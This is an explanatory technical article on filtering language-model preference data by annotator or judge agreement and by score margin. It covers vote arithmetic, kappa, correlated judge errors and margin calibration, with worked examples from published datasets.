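# Filtering preference data by agreement and score margin

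## Preference pairs, noisy labels and what a filter does

Preference data record which of two responses people like better, and developers use them to adjust language models that have already learned to write text. Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected. The label comes from a human annotator or from a judge, a language model prompted to compare the two responses. Some labels are wrong, and people disagree about other pairs, so before training, dataset builders often run a filter, a rule that discards pairs whose labels look unreliable. Common filters use either agreement (how many annotators or judges picked the same response) or the score margin (the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one).

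*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an open NVIDIA dataset, includes an example preference pair in its annotation guidelines. The prompt asks for a list of four ways to increase the emission of oxygen, with the items marked by lower-case letters starting from D. Response 1 uses the markers d to g and suggests planting trees, growing algae, creating green spaces and keeping indoor plants. Response 2 uses capitals, and two of its four items are respiration and exercise, which consume oxygen. Response 1 is graded "much better" in the guidelines.

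Three to five annotators graded each pair in the dataset on a scale from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better). The scale has no zero because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of calling a tie. Suppose four people grade the oxygen pair −3, −3, −2 and 1, and the last person missed the instruction about letters. Wang and colleagues take the three grades closest to each other, average them (−2.67) and round to −3, so Response 1 becomes the chosen response.

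The researchers dropped a pair if its three closest grades still spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of tasks. They also dropped any pair whose average grade rounded to zero, which removed 22% of the remainder and left 7,118 pairs. This second rule can drop a pair even when most graders prefer the same response. For example, grades of −1, −1 and 1 favor Response 1 by two to one, but their average of −0.33 rounds to zero.

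### From pairs to a trained model

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each response a numerical score. The usual way to fit one uses the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

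Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels probable, by lowering this loss on each pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Suppose the model already scores Response 1 in the oxygen pair 2 points above Response 2. The loss is 0.13 if the label is correct and 2.13 if it is reversed. The size of the correction to the score difference is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the label, which is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the reversed one. A reversed label therefore produces a correction about seven times as large as a correct label on the same pair, and the ratio grows as the model becomes more confident in the correct ranking.

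Noisy labels are a good reason to filter, though the argument is easy to overstate. If one label in five on some type of pair is reversed at random, the best-fitting score difference is log(0.8/0.2), about 1.4, which is smaller than with clean labels but has the right sign. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If annotators regularly miss false statements in confident prose, collecting more similar labels will not average the mistake away.

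Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and applies the same sigmoid loss to the language model itself. In DPO, a response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen reference copy.

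### Four reasons for disagreement

When one annotator picks Response 1 and another picks Response 2, at least four different things may have happened.

The pair may be mislabelled, meaning that the worse response is marked as preferred. This can happen when an annotator misses "lower case" in the oxygen prompt or clicks the wrong button.

A preference pair may be a near tie. Another example in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines compares two short paragraphs on renewable energy, one mentioning public health and the other future generations. The guidelines grade one "better", but half the annotators could easily prefer the other. *Lecture 8* shows two nearly interchangeable answers that ChatGPT offered a user for comparison. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) even reports pairs with two identical responses in HH-RLHF, an early open dataset from the AI company Anthropic.

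In a hard pair, one response is better, but it is difficult to tell which. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give a prompt about finding a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. An annotator who knows some number theory rejects this response at once, but anyone else sees a fluent answer that mentions a famous name.

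Finally, a pair is contested when competent people disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues cite the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, which has one response of 356 words and another of 53; someone can prefer the shorter one without making a mistake.

There is no sharp line between these cases. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), which examined HH-RLHF pairs by hand, describes annotators who agree about what a response contains but disagree about how serious a flaw is. Such disagreement could come from poor judgement or from different values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses only two categories, annotation errors and subjective disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that annotation responses often represent no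 genuine preference, which would mean that some labels are answers people made up because the form required one.

A single vote cannot distinguish any of this, since it contains one bit, Response 1 or Response 2. In the data file, a slip on the oxygen pair looks exactly like an honest report of taste on the necklace pair. More votes help with slips, because other annotators will usually outvote them. They help much less elsewhere. Annotators who guess on a hard pair, toss a mental coin on a near tie or divide by taste on a contested pair can all produce the same even split. (On a hard pair the majority may also be confidently wrong, and then extra votes make the bad label look better.)

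Grading the strength of each preference does not solve the problem either. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines reserve "slightly better" for a difference that is "minor or a matter of personal preference", so near ties and contested pairs get the same grade. Separating the causes requires other evidence. An expert can settle the number-theory question but not the necklace one. Asking the same annotator again after a week also helps, because people with a settled taste tend to repeat their choice, while people who were guessing often do not. Written reasons for each choice, which the HelpSteer2-Preference annotators had to give, are probably the easiest evidence to collect.

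An ordinary filter uses none of this. It compares one number, a vote share or a score margin, with a threshold, and any of the four causes can put a pair on the wrong side. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) excludes pairs with widely spread grades because the spread suggests that the task was too subjective "or that annotators missed important aspects", so the same rule removes both kinds of pair.

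The effect of removing a pair depends on why it was filtered out. Removing a mislabelled pair improves the data, and removing a near tie loses little. Removing a hard pair with a correct label may lose an example that would teach a model to catch a subtle error. Removing a contested pair loses evidence that people differ. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they studied to taste and underspecified prompts, and they reject the standard practice of treating dissent as noise.

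### Precision, coverage and agreement

Label precision is the share of kept pairs whose label is correct, and coverage is the share of the original pairs that the filter keeps. The two HelpSteer2-Preference rules together have a coverage of about 70% (0.90 × 0.78). Measuring coverage only requires counting pairs, but measuring precision requires a more trustworthy label to compare with, from an expert or a mathematical check. Precision has no clear meaning on contested pairs, because neither label is the correct one, so those pairs are best counted separately.

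Builders more often report agreement between annotators, which needs no trusted label. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators pick the same response. Two people who ignored the responses entirely would still agree on some pairs, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (raw agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives worked examples for two invented sets of 100 pairs.

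| How the builder ordered the responses | Both pick Response 1 | Both pick Response 2 | Annotators differ | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Stronger model always first | 82 | 2 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.11 |

In the top row one annotator picks Response 1 on 50 pairs and the other on 60, so chance alone gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. In the bottom row each picks Response 1 on 90 pairs, and chance gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Raw agreement is higher there, but almost all of it comes from a shared habit of picking Response 1. (The habit may be perfectly sound if the stronger model really does write better answers. Kappa cannot settle that.)

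For graded labels, the HelpSteer papers use a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more than one between −1 and 1. In HelpSteer2-Preference, it was 0.489 on the raw grades. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three closest grades for each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread grades, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose grades averaged zero. They take the final figure as a sign of good reliability. That seems too generous, because a filter that removes disagreement must raise a measure of agreement, whether or not it makes the labels more accurate.

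Suppose two annotators each label pairs by tossing a coin, and a filter keeps only the pairs on which they agree. Raw agreement on the kept pairs is 100% and kappa is 1, but label precision is 50%. Kappa is informative about the annotators only when it is computed before filtering.

### Where the method comes from

Filters of this type are older than language models. Brodley and Friedl, in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011, first published in 1999), filtered ordinary classification data, such as satellite measurements labeled by type of land cover. They split the training data into four parts, trained three different learning algorithms on three of the parts, and used the resulting classifiers to predict the labels in the fourth. They repeated this with each part held out in turn, so that every example had three predictions. Their majority filter discards an example if more than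 half of the classifiers contradict its label, while their consensus filter discards it only if all of them do.

The word "consensus" can mislead here. A unanimous filter for preference pairs is strict because it keeps a pair only if every committee member (every annotator, judge or reward model with a vote) prefers the same response. Brodley and Friedl's consensus filter requires unanimity to discard an example, so it is more lenient.

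To test the filters, they corrupted some labels by switching them between classes that experts considered easy to confuse. In one land-cover experiment, they corrupted about 435 of 3,063 training labels. The precision and coverage below are calculated from their counts, assuming all the other labels were right. The last column gives the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the remaining data and tested on uncorrupted labels.

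| Filter | Label precision | Coverage | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 100% | 76.5% |
| One algorithm | 95.0% | 68.4% | 82.4% |
| Majority of three | 96.4% | 70.8% | 85.0% |
| Consensus of three | 93.1% | 85.4% | 82.8% |

The majority filter threw out about 540 good examples and left about 80 bad ones. The consensus filter threw out about 190 good examples but left about 180 bad ones. Every later filter has the same trade-off. Brodley and Friedl found that majority filters did better on average on their data, which means that keeping bad labels hurt more than losing good ones. They recommend the majority filter when data are plentiful and the consensus filter when data are scarce.

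Filtering did not always help. With no added noise, it made no significant difference on the land-cover data, and on a set of outdoor images the majority filter lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy from 96.2% to 94.6%. On a dataset about the severity of bush fires, the majority filter cut the examples of days with a fire from 972 to about 49 but kept most of the days without one. A decision tree's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 70.6% after this filtering, but about 70% of all days had no fire, so a classifier could score about as well by never predicting one. Brodley and Friedl suspected that the measurements could not separate the severity levels, or that the labels were too subjective for an accurate filter. In preference terms, the data were full of hard and contested cases, and the filter deleted nearly all of them while overall accuracy rose.

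### The order of decisions

The builder of a filter first has to decide whether to measure votes, a score margin, or both, and whose judgments to use. The cut-off comes second because its meaning depends on those choices. A two-to-one vote among independent experts, for example, is different evidence from the same vote among near-identical judges. A stricter cut-off trades coverage for precision, so the choice should depend on how much data there is to spare and how many labels are wrong to begin with.

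The default is to drop flagged pairs, but a builder can also swap the chosen and rejected responses (flipping), record the vote share as a soft label instead of naming a single winner, or pay an expert to review the pair. Brodley and Friedl proposed relabelling as the next step for their own method. Flipping makes sense for a mislabelled pair but not for the necklace question, so the choice depends on which causes of disagreement are most common among the flagged pairs.

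The last decision is how to check the result. The 352 validation pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference went through the same two filters as the training pairs, so accuracy on them gives no direct evidence about the roughly 30% of tasks that the filters removed. A builder who wants that evidence has to set aside a random sample of pairs before filtering and have people label it more carefully than the rest.

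## Filtering by votes of annotators, judges and reward models

A vote filter needs at least two votes on every pair. These can come from several annotators, judges or reward models, or from one judge asked twice with the responses in swapped order. The sources differ greatly in price and in how much their voters tend to make the same mistakes. This tendency often matters more than the number of voters.

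### Several annotators per pair

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA paid annotators for the ratings that HelpSteer2-Preference later extended. Three annotators rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. If their ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it. The average was 3.41 annotators, which implies that about one item in five needed the extra two (3 + 2 × 0.205 = 3.41). Paying for five ratings of every item would have cost almost 50% more.

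At least two people also reviewed each annotation, and the vendor, Scale AI, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. The vendor and the researchers threw out about half of all annotations, so copying the process would take about two annotations for each one kept. Filtering annotators by agreement removes careless ones, but it can also remove someone who is right about hard pairs that the others get wrong.

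For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept three to five votes per pair but put more effort into choosing annotators. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions labeled the 40,476 pairs. Those judging science prompts needed a relevant degree, and those judging code needed software work experience. Wang and colleagues removed a pair if even one annotator voted that "neither response is valid".

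The choice of vendor may also affect what a filter removes. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm grades, with peaks near −2 and 2. Annotators from another vendor, Translated, graded the multilingual pairs and hedged more, with average grades that peak near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in training, though they suggest the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. Whatever the cause, a rule that drops pairs with an average grade of zero will remove more of the multilingual data.

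Both preference datasets keep a pair only if its three closest grades are within two points of each other. This rule can never drop a pair that has five grades. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero, so at least three of the five grades have the same sign, and grades with the same sign differ by at most two points. Every pair that the rule dropped must therefore have had fewer than five usable grades.

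If five annotators grade a pair −3, −3, −3, 3 and 3, the rule labels it −3, the strongest possible label, on a vote of three to two. Yet it discards a pair that three annotators grade −1, −1 and 2, although they disagree much less. Anyone using this rule should either collect the same number of votes for every pair or make the permitted spread depend on the number of votes.

An even number of voters can tie. MultiPref, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, has four annotations per pair. Its annotators agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.268, compared with 0.389 for HelpSteer2 by Zhang and colleagues' calculation. Anyone building a dataset with four votes per pair has to decide in advance whether to drop tied pairs, collect a fifth vote or assign a soft label of 0.5.

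Expert votes take far more time to collect. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare research plans from two models. They allowed 45 minutes per comparison and collected three votes on each of 100 pairs, for a total of 225 hours. This is too slow for labeling a large training set, but realistic for a small set of trusted labels on difficult material.

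### Several judges, or one judge asked twice

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, used three language models as judges to build training data for SURE, a reward model that scores corrections of ungrammatical sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 each chose between two corrections of the same sentence and could not call a tie. They voted on 8,093 pairs, and all three agreed on 4,846 (59.9%). The researchers discarded the rest and drew 2,400 training pairs at random from the unanimous ones. Each vote takes a model call, so the 4,846 usable pairs required 24,279 calls, or about five per pair.

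Asking one judge twice is cheaper, and it targets one specific fault. Judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Human annotators show a little of this too: in HelpSteer2-Preference, they preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues contrast this gap of about five points with a 2023 estimate of 25% to 75% for position bias in GPT-4 and Claude. (Part of the human gap may also come from stronger models having written more of the second responses.)

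NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes the usual remedy for position bias. The judge compares the two responses twice, with their order swapped the second time, and the pair is kept only if the judge picks the same response both times. In its early preference datasets, NVIDIA used this check for prompts without an objective answer. For mathematics problems with known answers and instructions that a program could verify, NVIDIA labeled a correct response as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected, so no vote was needed.

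Suppose a judge picks whichever response comes first on 30 of 100 pairs, and picks the better response on 56 of the other 70. If the builder asks about each pair once, with the responses in random order, the judge will be right on about 71 pairs (56 plus half of 30). If the builder asks twice, once in each order, the judge contradicts itself on the 30 pairs and the filter drops them. Of the remaining 70 labels, 80% are correct.

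There is an exact relation behind this example. When a judge contradicts itself, one of its two answers is right and the other is wrong, so its accuracy on those pairs is 0.5 on average. It follows that

coverage × (precision − 0.5) = accuracy − 0.5

where accuracy is the judge's average over both orders. In the example, 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. A judge with an accuracy of 0.54 has only 0.04 to work with, so it could keep 10% of pairs at 90% precision or 50% of pairs at 58%, but it could not do well on both.

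NVIDIA compared its judge with its reward model on RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks pairs of responses correctly. In the category where the two responses are hardest to tell apart, the judge scored 0.54 and the reward model 0.87, and NVIDIA switched to the reward model for later datasets.

Swapping the order of the responses also misses any bias toward features of the responses themselves. A judge that favours long answers will pick the longer one in either position, and the check will count this as consistency.

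### Several reward models

A reward model scores one response at a time, so the order of the responses cannot affect its scores. It also needs fewer calls than a pairwise judge when each prompt has many responses. Ranking four responses takes four calls to a reward model, while a judge comparing all six pairs in both orders needs twelve. In a committee of reward models, each model votes for the response it scores higher, and the filter counts the votes and ignores the score margins.

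NVIDIA relied on a single reward model. PrefCleanBench, a benchmark of data-cleaning methods, includes methods that use votes among several reward models. The pipeline behind the Skywork reward models uses related consistency checks.

Independent reward models are hard to find. Wang and colleagues note that the Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference datasets were both assembled from existing collections, including HelpSteer2. Three reward models, one trained on each of these three datasets, would therefore have learned partly from the same labels, including the same wrong ones.

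### What a vote is worth if judges are independent

The simplest case is a committee in which every judge picks the better response with probability p and the judges make their errors independently. Suppose that a judges vote for Response 1 and b vote for Response 2. If Response 1 is better, the probability of those particular votes is p^a × (1 − p)^b. If Response 2 is better, it is (1 − p)^a × p^b. Before the vote, either response was equally likely to be the better one, so the odds in favour of Response 1 are the first probability divided by the second:

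odds = (p / (1 − p))^(votes for − votes against)

The odds that the majority label is right depend only on its lead, not on the total number of votes. If each judge is right with probability p = 0.75, each vote of lead multiplies the odds by 3. A 3–0 vote gives odds of 27 to 1, or a 96.4% probability that the label is right. A 2–1, 3–2 or 6–5 vote gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, which is no better than asking one judge.

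Three such judges all agree on 43.8% of pairs (0.75³ + 0.25³), so a unanimous filter keeps that share of the data, with 96.4% precision. Keeping every pair with its majority label gives 84.4% precision. The table extends this to five judges, and its last column is the number of votes collected divided by the share of pairs kept.

| Rule (p = 0.75) | Coverage | Label precision | Votes per kept pair |
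|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 100% | 75.0% | 1.0 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 84.4% | 3.0 |
| All three | 43.8% | 96.4% | 6.9 |
| Majority of five | 100% | 89.6% | 5.0 |
| At least four of five | 64.8% | 97.6% | 7.7 |
| All five | 23.8% | 99.6% | 21.0 |

Requiring four votes out of five gives higher coverage and precision than requiring three out of three, and each kept pair costs only slightly more. Requiring all five votes is a poor choice here because it discards nearly two thirds of the pairs that the four-vote rule would keep and raises precision by only two points.

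A builder can do better still by letting the number of votes vary, collecting two at a time and stopping as soon as one response leads by two. The odds that the label is correct are then 9 to 1, so every pair gets a label with 90% precision. Two votes agree with probability 0.625, and if they disagree the count returns to level, so the average pair needs 2 / 0.625 = 3.2 votes. This is slightly more accurate than a majority of five and uses about two thirds as many votes. HelpSteer2 uses a cruder version of the same idea, adding two annotators after a disagreement. Real pairs need a limit on the number of rounds, because votes on a near tie or a contested pair may keep splitting indefinitely.

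### Creating a label and auditing one

So far, the label has come from the votes. Many builders instead start with a labeled dataset and use a committee to check the labels. This changes the arithmetic because the existing label counts as one more vote, with its own accuracy.

The table shows how the pairs divide by the number of judges who support the old label, assuming that 75% of the old labels are right and that three independent judges are each right 75% of the time.

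| Judges supporting the old label | Share of pairs | Old label is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.0% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 11.7% | 10.0% |

If the filter drops a pair when most judges oppose its label, it keeps the pairs in the top two rows, with 67% coverage and 94% precision. If it drops a pair only when all three judges oppose the label, coverage is 88% and precision is 84%.

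Requiring a unanimous vote is strict when the votes create a label and lenient when they reject one. Brodley and Friedl's consensus filter was lenient because it required unanimity to reject a label. A description such as "we used unanimous agreement among three judges" is ambiguous unless it also states whether the judges had to agree to keep the pair or to remove it.

The right rule for an audit also depends on how accurate the old labels are. If experts made them and 95% are right, a two-to-one vote by judges with 75% accuracy is not reliable enough to overrule them. Out of every 100 pairs, the majority rule discards about 15 correct labels and 4 wrong ones, while the lenient rule discards about 1.5 correct labels and 2 wrong ones.

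The calculation also assumes that the judges' errors are independent of those in the old labels, which is often untrue. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, and Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. A judge with the same bias would approve the labels that resulted from it.

### A test on grammar corrections

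Ryu and colleagues checked their three judges on SEEDA, a benchmark of grammar corrections that people have already compared. GPT-4.1-mini matched the human preference on 76.0% of pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 80.5% and Grok 4.3 on 75.5%. The majority label matched on 79.0%, slightly below Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. Among the pairs with a unanimous vote, the label matched on 83.1%.

Independent judges with these three accuracies would have reached about 87% by majority and 98% by unanimity. The reported figures fall well short, and they also reveal how often the judges agreed. A test set of 200 pairs fits all five numbers exactly. The judges agree on 160 pairs and match the human label on 133 of them; on the other 40, the majority matches it on 25. (These counts are a reconstruction from the percentages, and a larger test set with the same proportions would fit equally well.)

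| | Independent judges | Reported or reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label matches the human one | 87% | 79.0% |
| Unanimous label matches the human one | 98% | 83.1% |
| Share of pairs with a unanimous vote | 47% | 80% |
| 2–1 label matches the human one | 77% | 62.5% |
| All three judges contradict the human label | 1.1% | 13.5% |

In the last row, the three judges jointly contradicted the human label about twelve times as often as independent judges would have.

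When all three judges agree on a pair, any one of them would have supplied the same label. The extra votes in the unanimous filter therefore corrected no labels on the pairs it kept and only identified pairs to discard. That can justify the extra votes, but the filter's 83.1% is not directly comparable with a single judge's 80.5% on the full set, because the pairs it kept are easier.

Ryu and colleagues then ran a human check on pairs from their pipeline. Four annotators compared the corrections in 50 retained pairs (3–0 votes) and 50 discarded pairs (2–1 votes), and could also answer "difficult". The researchers counted a consensus when at least three of the four picked the same correction.

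| Judges' vote | Human consensus matches the judges | Human consensus contradicts the judges | No human consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0, retained | 24 | 7 | 19 |
| 2–1, discarded | 11 | 8 | 31 |

People reached a consensus on 31 of the retained pairs and 19 of the discarded ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027). That consensus matched the judges on 24 of the 31 retained pairs (77.4%) and 11 of the 19 discarded pairs (57.9%). Because the counts are small, the 95% interval for this 19.5-point gap is wide, running from roughly −7 to 46 points. The check is decent evidence that unanimous judges select pairs on which people also tend to agree, but weaker evidence that the labels are more often right.

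More than a third of the retained pairs had no human consensus, so a unanimous vote of judges does not mean that a pair has a clear answer. People endorsed the labels of at least 11 of the 50 discarded pairs, so filtering also lost some useful data.

### Shared errors and noisy references

The shortfall may come from errors the judges share or from errors in the human labels used to grade the judges. The two are easy to confuse because when all three judges are right and the human label is wrong, the judges appear to share an error.

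Noise in the reference labels could explain much of this. If the judges were independent and 91% accurate, but 17% of the human labels were wrong, a single judge would appear to be 77% accurate, which is the average that Ryu and colleagues found. Unanimous labels would be almost perfect but would appear to be only 83% accurate. Noise alone doesn't explain all the results, because it predicts 82% accuracy for the majority vote, where the observed figure was 79%, and 77% for the 2–1 labels, where it was 62.5%. These gaps suggest that the judges share some errors, but the evidence is thin because there were perhaps only 40 split votes.

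Human labels can be this noisy. In the check on SURE's pairs, two annotators gave the same answer on a retained pair only 49.7% of the time, with three answers to choose from. All three experts recruited by Goel and colleagues agreed on only 33 research goals, even though they had 45 minutes for each comparison.

Shared errors, for their part, do not require judges to copy each other. It is enough that some pairs are harder than others. Suppose judges are 95% accurate on half the pairs and 55% accurate on the other half, and their errors are independent within each half. Their average accuracy is still 75%, but a unanimous vote is now right 91.8% of the time instead of 96.4%, a majority 78.4% instead of 84.4%, and a 2–1 vote only 61.4%. The last figure is close to what Ryu and colleagues' judges managed on split votes. (About 84% of the pairs that the unanimous filter drops in this example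 come from the hard half.)

Judges may also have the same blind spots because they learned from similar data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* sounds like a slogan, but it is the title of a measurement. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten open-weight judges. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

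For ten judges, this gives 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5 effective votes. At the same correlation, three judges give 2.1 effective votes and five give 2.7, and no number of judges can exceed 4.9. Going from three judges to ten more than triples the cost but adds only about 1.4 effective votes.

The discount applies to unanimous votes too. If the judges were independent with p = 0.75, a 10–0 vote would put the odds at 59,049 to 1. With 3.5 effective votes, they are closer to 47 to 1. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula describes the variance of an average rather than the odds on one pair. Statistical tests need the same correction. A comparison of two datasets with ten votes on each of 1,000 pairs has 1,000 observations, and treating the votes as 10,000 separate observations makes chance differences look real.

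*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found even less independence, about 2.2 effective votes in a panel of nine. Adding judges beyond the fifth had negligible benefit, and the effective number levelled off at roughly 2.3 to 3.1, depending on the dataset. A better weighting of the votes could not help, because weighting adds no new information.

Choosing more varied judges seems to help somewhat. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. Judges from the same model family also shared more errors than judges from different families on UltraFeedback. Even so, the ten judges there amounted to only 3.36 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. A builder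 should avoid filling a committee with near-copies of one model, but should not expect judges from three model families to provide three independent votes.

Both papers report correlations for particular sets of judges and data, and a builder's own committee may do better or worse. A builder can check by having trusted people label a few hundred random pairs and counting how often two judges are wrong together. If two judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 4% of pairs. If both are wrong on 12%, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the second judge adds only a third of an independent vote.

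### When the best judge beats the committee

Adding a weak judge can make a committee worse than its best member. Goel and colleagues compared three judges with the majority vote of their experts on which of two research plans was better overall. They calculated the margins of error in the table by resampling the data.

| Judge | Agreement with the expert majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% ± 9.4 | 0.44 |
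| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73.9% ± 9.2 | 0.27 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 50.0% ± 10.6 | 0.08 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% ± 9.4 | 0.30 |

The three-judge majority matched the experts six points less often than GPT-5-Thinking did alone. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be chance, but there is no arithmetic reason to expect a gain. If two judges are better than chance and the third guesses, the third randomly decides every dispute between the other two. The majority is then exactly as accurate as the average of the two good judges, here 74.6%, even though the builder pays for three votes.

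Raw agreement overstates how well all of these judges perform. The experts preferred the newly trained model's plans in 70.0% of their annotations, so a judge that always picked that model would match about 70% of their votes without reading the plans. Kappa corrects for this, and it separates GPT-5-Thinking from Gemini-2.5-Pro much more clearly than raw agreement does.

Ryu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked judges which correction was more faithful to the original sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the benchmark on 68.5% of pairs, Grok 4.3 on 47.0% and GPT-4.1-mini on 39.5%, and their majority vote matched it on 49.0%. A judge that is right less than half the time harms a vote more than random guessing would, because it tends to tip split votes towards the wrong answer. In the researchers' human check, however, the judges' faithfulness labels matched the human consensus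 on 21 of 25 retained pairs, so the low scores may have come partly from the benchmark's reference labels.

A builder with a few hundred trusted labels can test each judge before including it in the vote. If one judge is clearly better than the others, the sensible baseline is that judge alone, run once with the responses in each order. A committee has to beat this baseline at the same coverage to justify running the extra judges. Neither study reported that comparison.

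## Filtering by score margin

If three reward models each score Response 1 higher, the vote is 3–0 whether their leads are small or large. A margin filter uses the size of the lead, so it can run on a single scorer.

The margin can come from three sources. An annotator can rate how strong a preference is, for example "slightly better" or "much better". A judge can score each response on a scale such as 0 to 9, and the builder subtracts one score from the other. The builder can do the same with reward model scores, which have no fixed range. A margin of 2 means something different in each case, even though the numbers look interchangeable in a data file.

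### Strength ratings from annotators

Meta collected strength ratings along with more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models. Annotators had to pick a response and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure" (*Llama 2*, 2023). The HelpSteer2-Preference scale is very similar, and the rule of dropping pairs whose average grade rounds to zero is already a margin filter.

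*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its reward model on all its preference data after removing pairs with similar responses. A builder who adopts this rule has to decide whether "similar" refers to quality or to wording. Filtering by strength ratings would drop two equally good essays that argue opposite cases, but keep two nearly identical proofs if a single sign made one of them wrong. Filtering by text similarity would do the opposite. Meta published less about Llama 4. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published methods, found only a vague mention in the model card of classifiers that help select high-quality prompts and responses.

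One way to test strength ratings is to have the same people repeat their comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test. Participants compared two answers to a question they had asked in the past, only one of which drew on stored memories about them. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 51 of them (68.0%).

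| Original rating | Same response picked again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |

The difference has the expected direction, but the sample is so small that its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 37 points. (The scale also had an "about the same" option, so a slight preference that faded into a tie presumably counts as a change.)

Suppose each annotator has a settled preference and reports it with probability q each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is then q² + (1 − q)², so a repeat rate of 73.9% implies a q of about 0.85, and 58.6% implies about 0.71. Under this simple model, about 15% of the "much better" labels and 29% of the "slightly better" labels contradict the annotator's own preference.

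The researchers responded by fitting and testing their reward model only on "much better" pairs, which made up 291 of the 673 pairs on which participants had expressed a preference. The reported accuracy of 72.8% therefore covers only 43% of those preferences, and accuracy could be much lower on the rest.

### From a margin to a probability

For reward-model scores, the Bradley-Terry formula converts a margin into the probability that the chosen response is preferred. A margin of 0.2 gives 55%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. A cut at 1 therefore appears to keep only pairs where at least 73% of annotators would pick the chosen response.

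This holds only if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that people really do pick a response about 73% of the time when the scorer gives it a 73% chance. An accurate scorer can still be miscalibrated. Doubling every score from a reward model leaves its rankings and accuracy unchanged but doubles every margin, so a 73% pair becomes an 88% pair. Training for too long on the same pairs can have a similar effect, because it can keep lowering the loss by widening the margins on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

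Judge scores need even more care. A 7 and a 9 are two steps apart on a scale that someone wrote into a prompt, and a step doesn't correspond to any particular odds that one response is preferred over the other.

A few hundred trusted labels can calibrate the margins. The builder groups the pairs by margin, counts how often the higher-scoring response is the better one, and fits a constant k in sigmoid(k × margin). If 73% of the pairs with margins near 2 are ranked correctly, k is 0.5, and a builder who wants 88% accuracy needs a margin of 4. k may differ between subjects, because a scorer can be reliable on recipes and close to guessing on number theory while producing similar margins on both.

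Even a calibrated margin only predicts how people would divide, and near ties, hard pairs and contested pairs can all have margins near zero.

### Signed and absolute cuts

A score margin is negative when the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one. Filtering by signed margin first removes the pairs with the most negative margins, then near ties. Filtering by absolute margin removes near ties first and keeps pairs with a large gap, whichever response scores higher.

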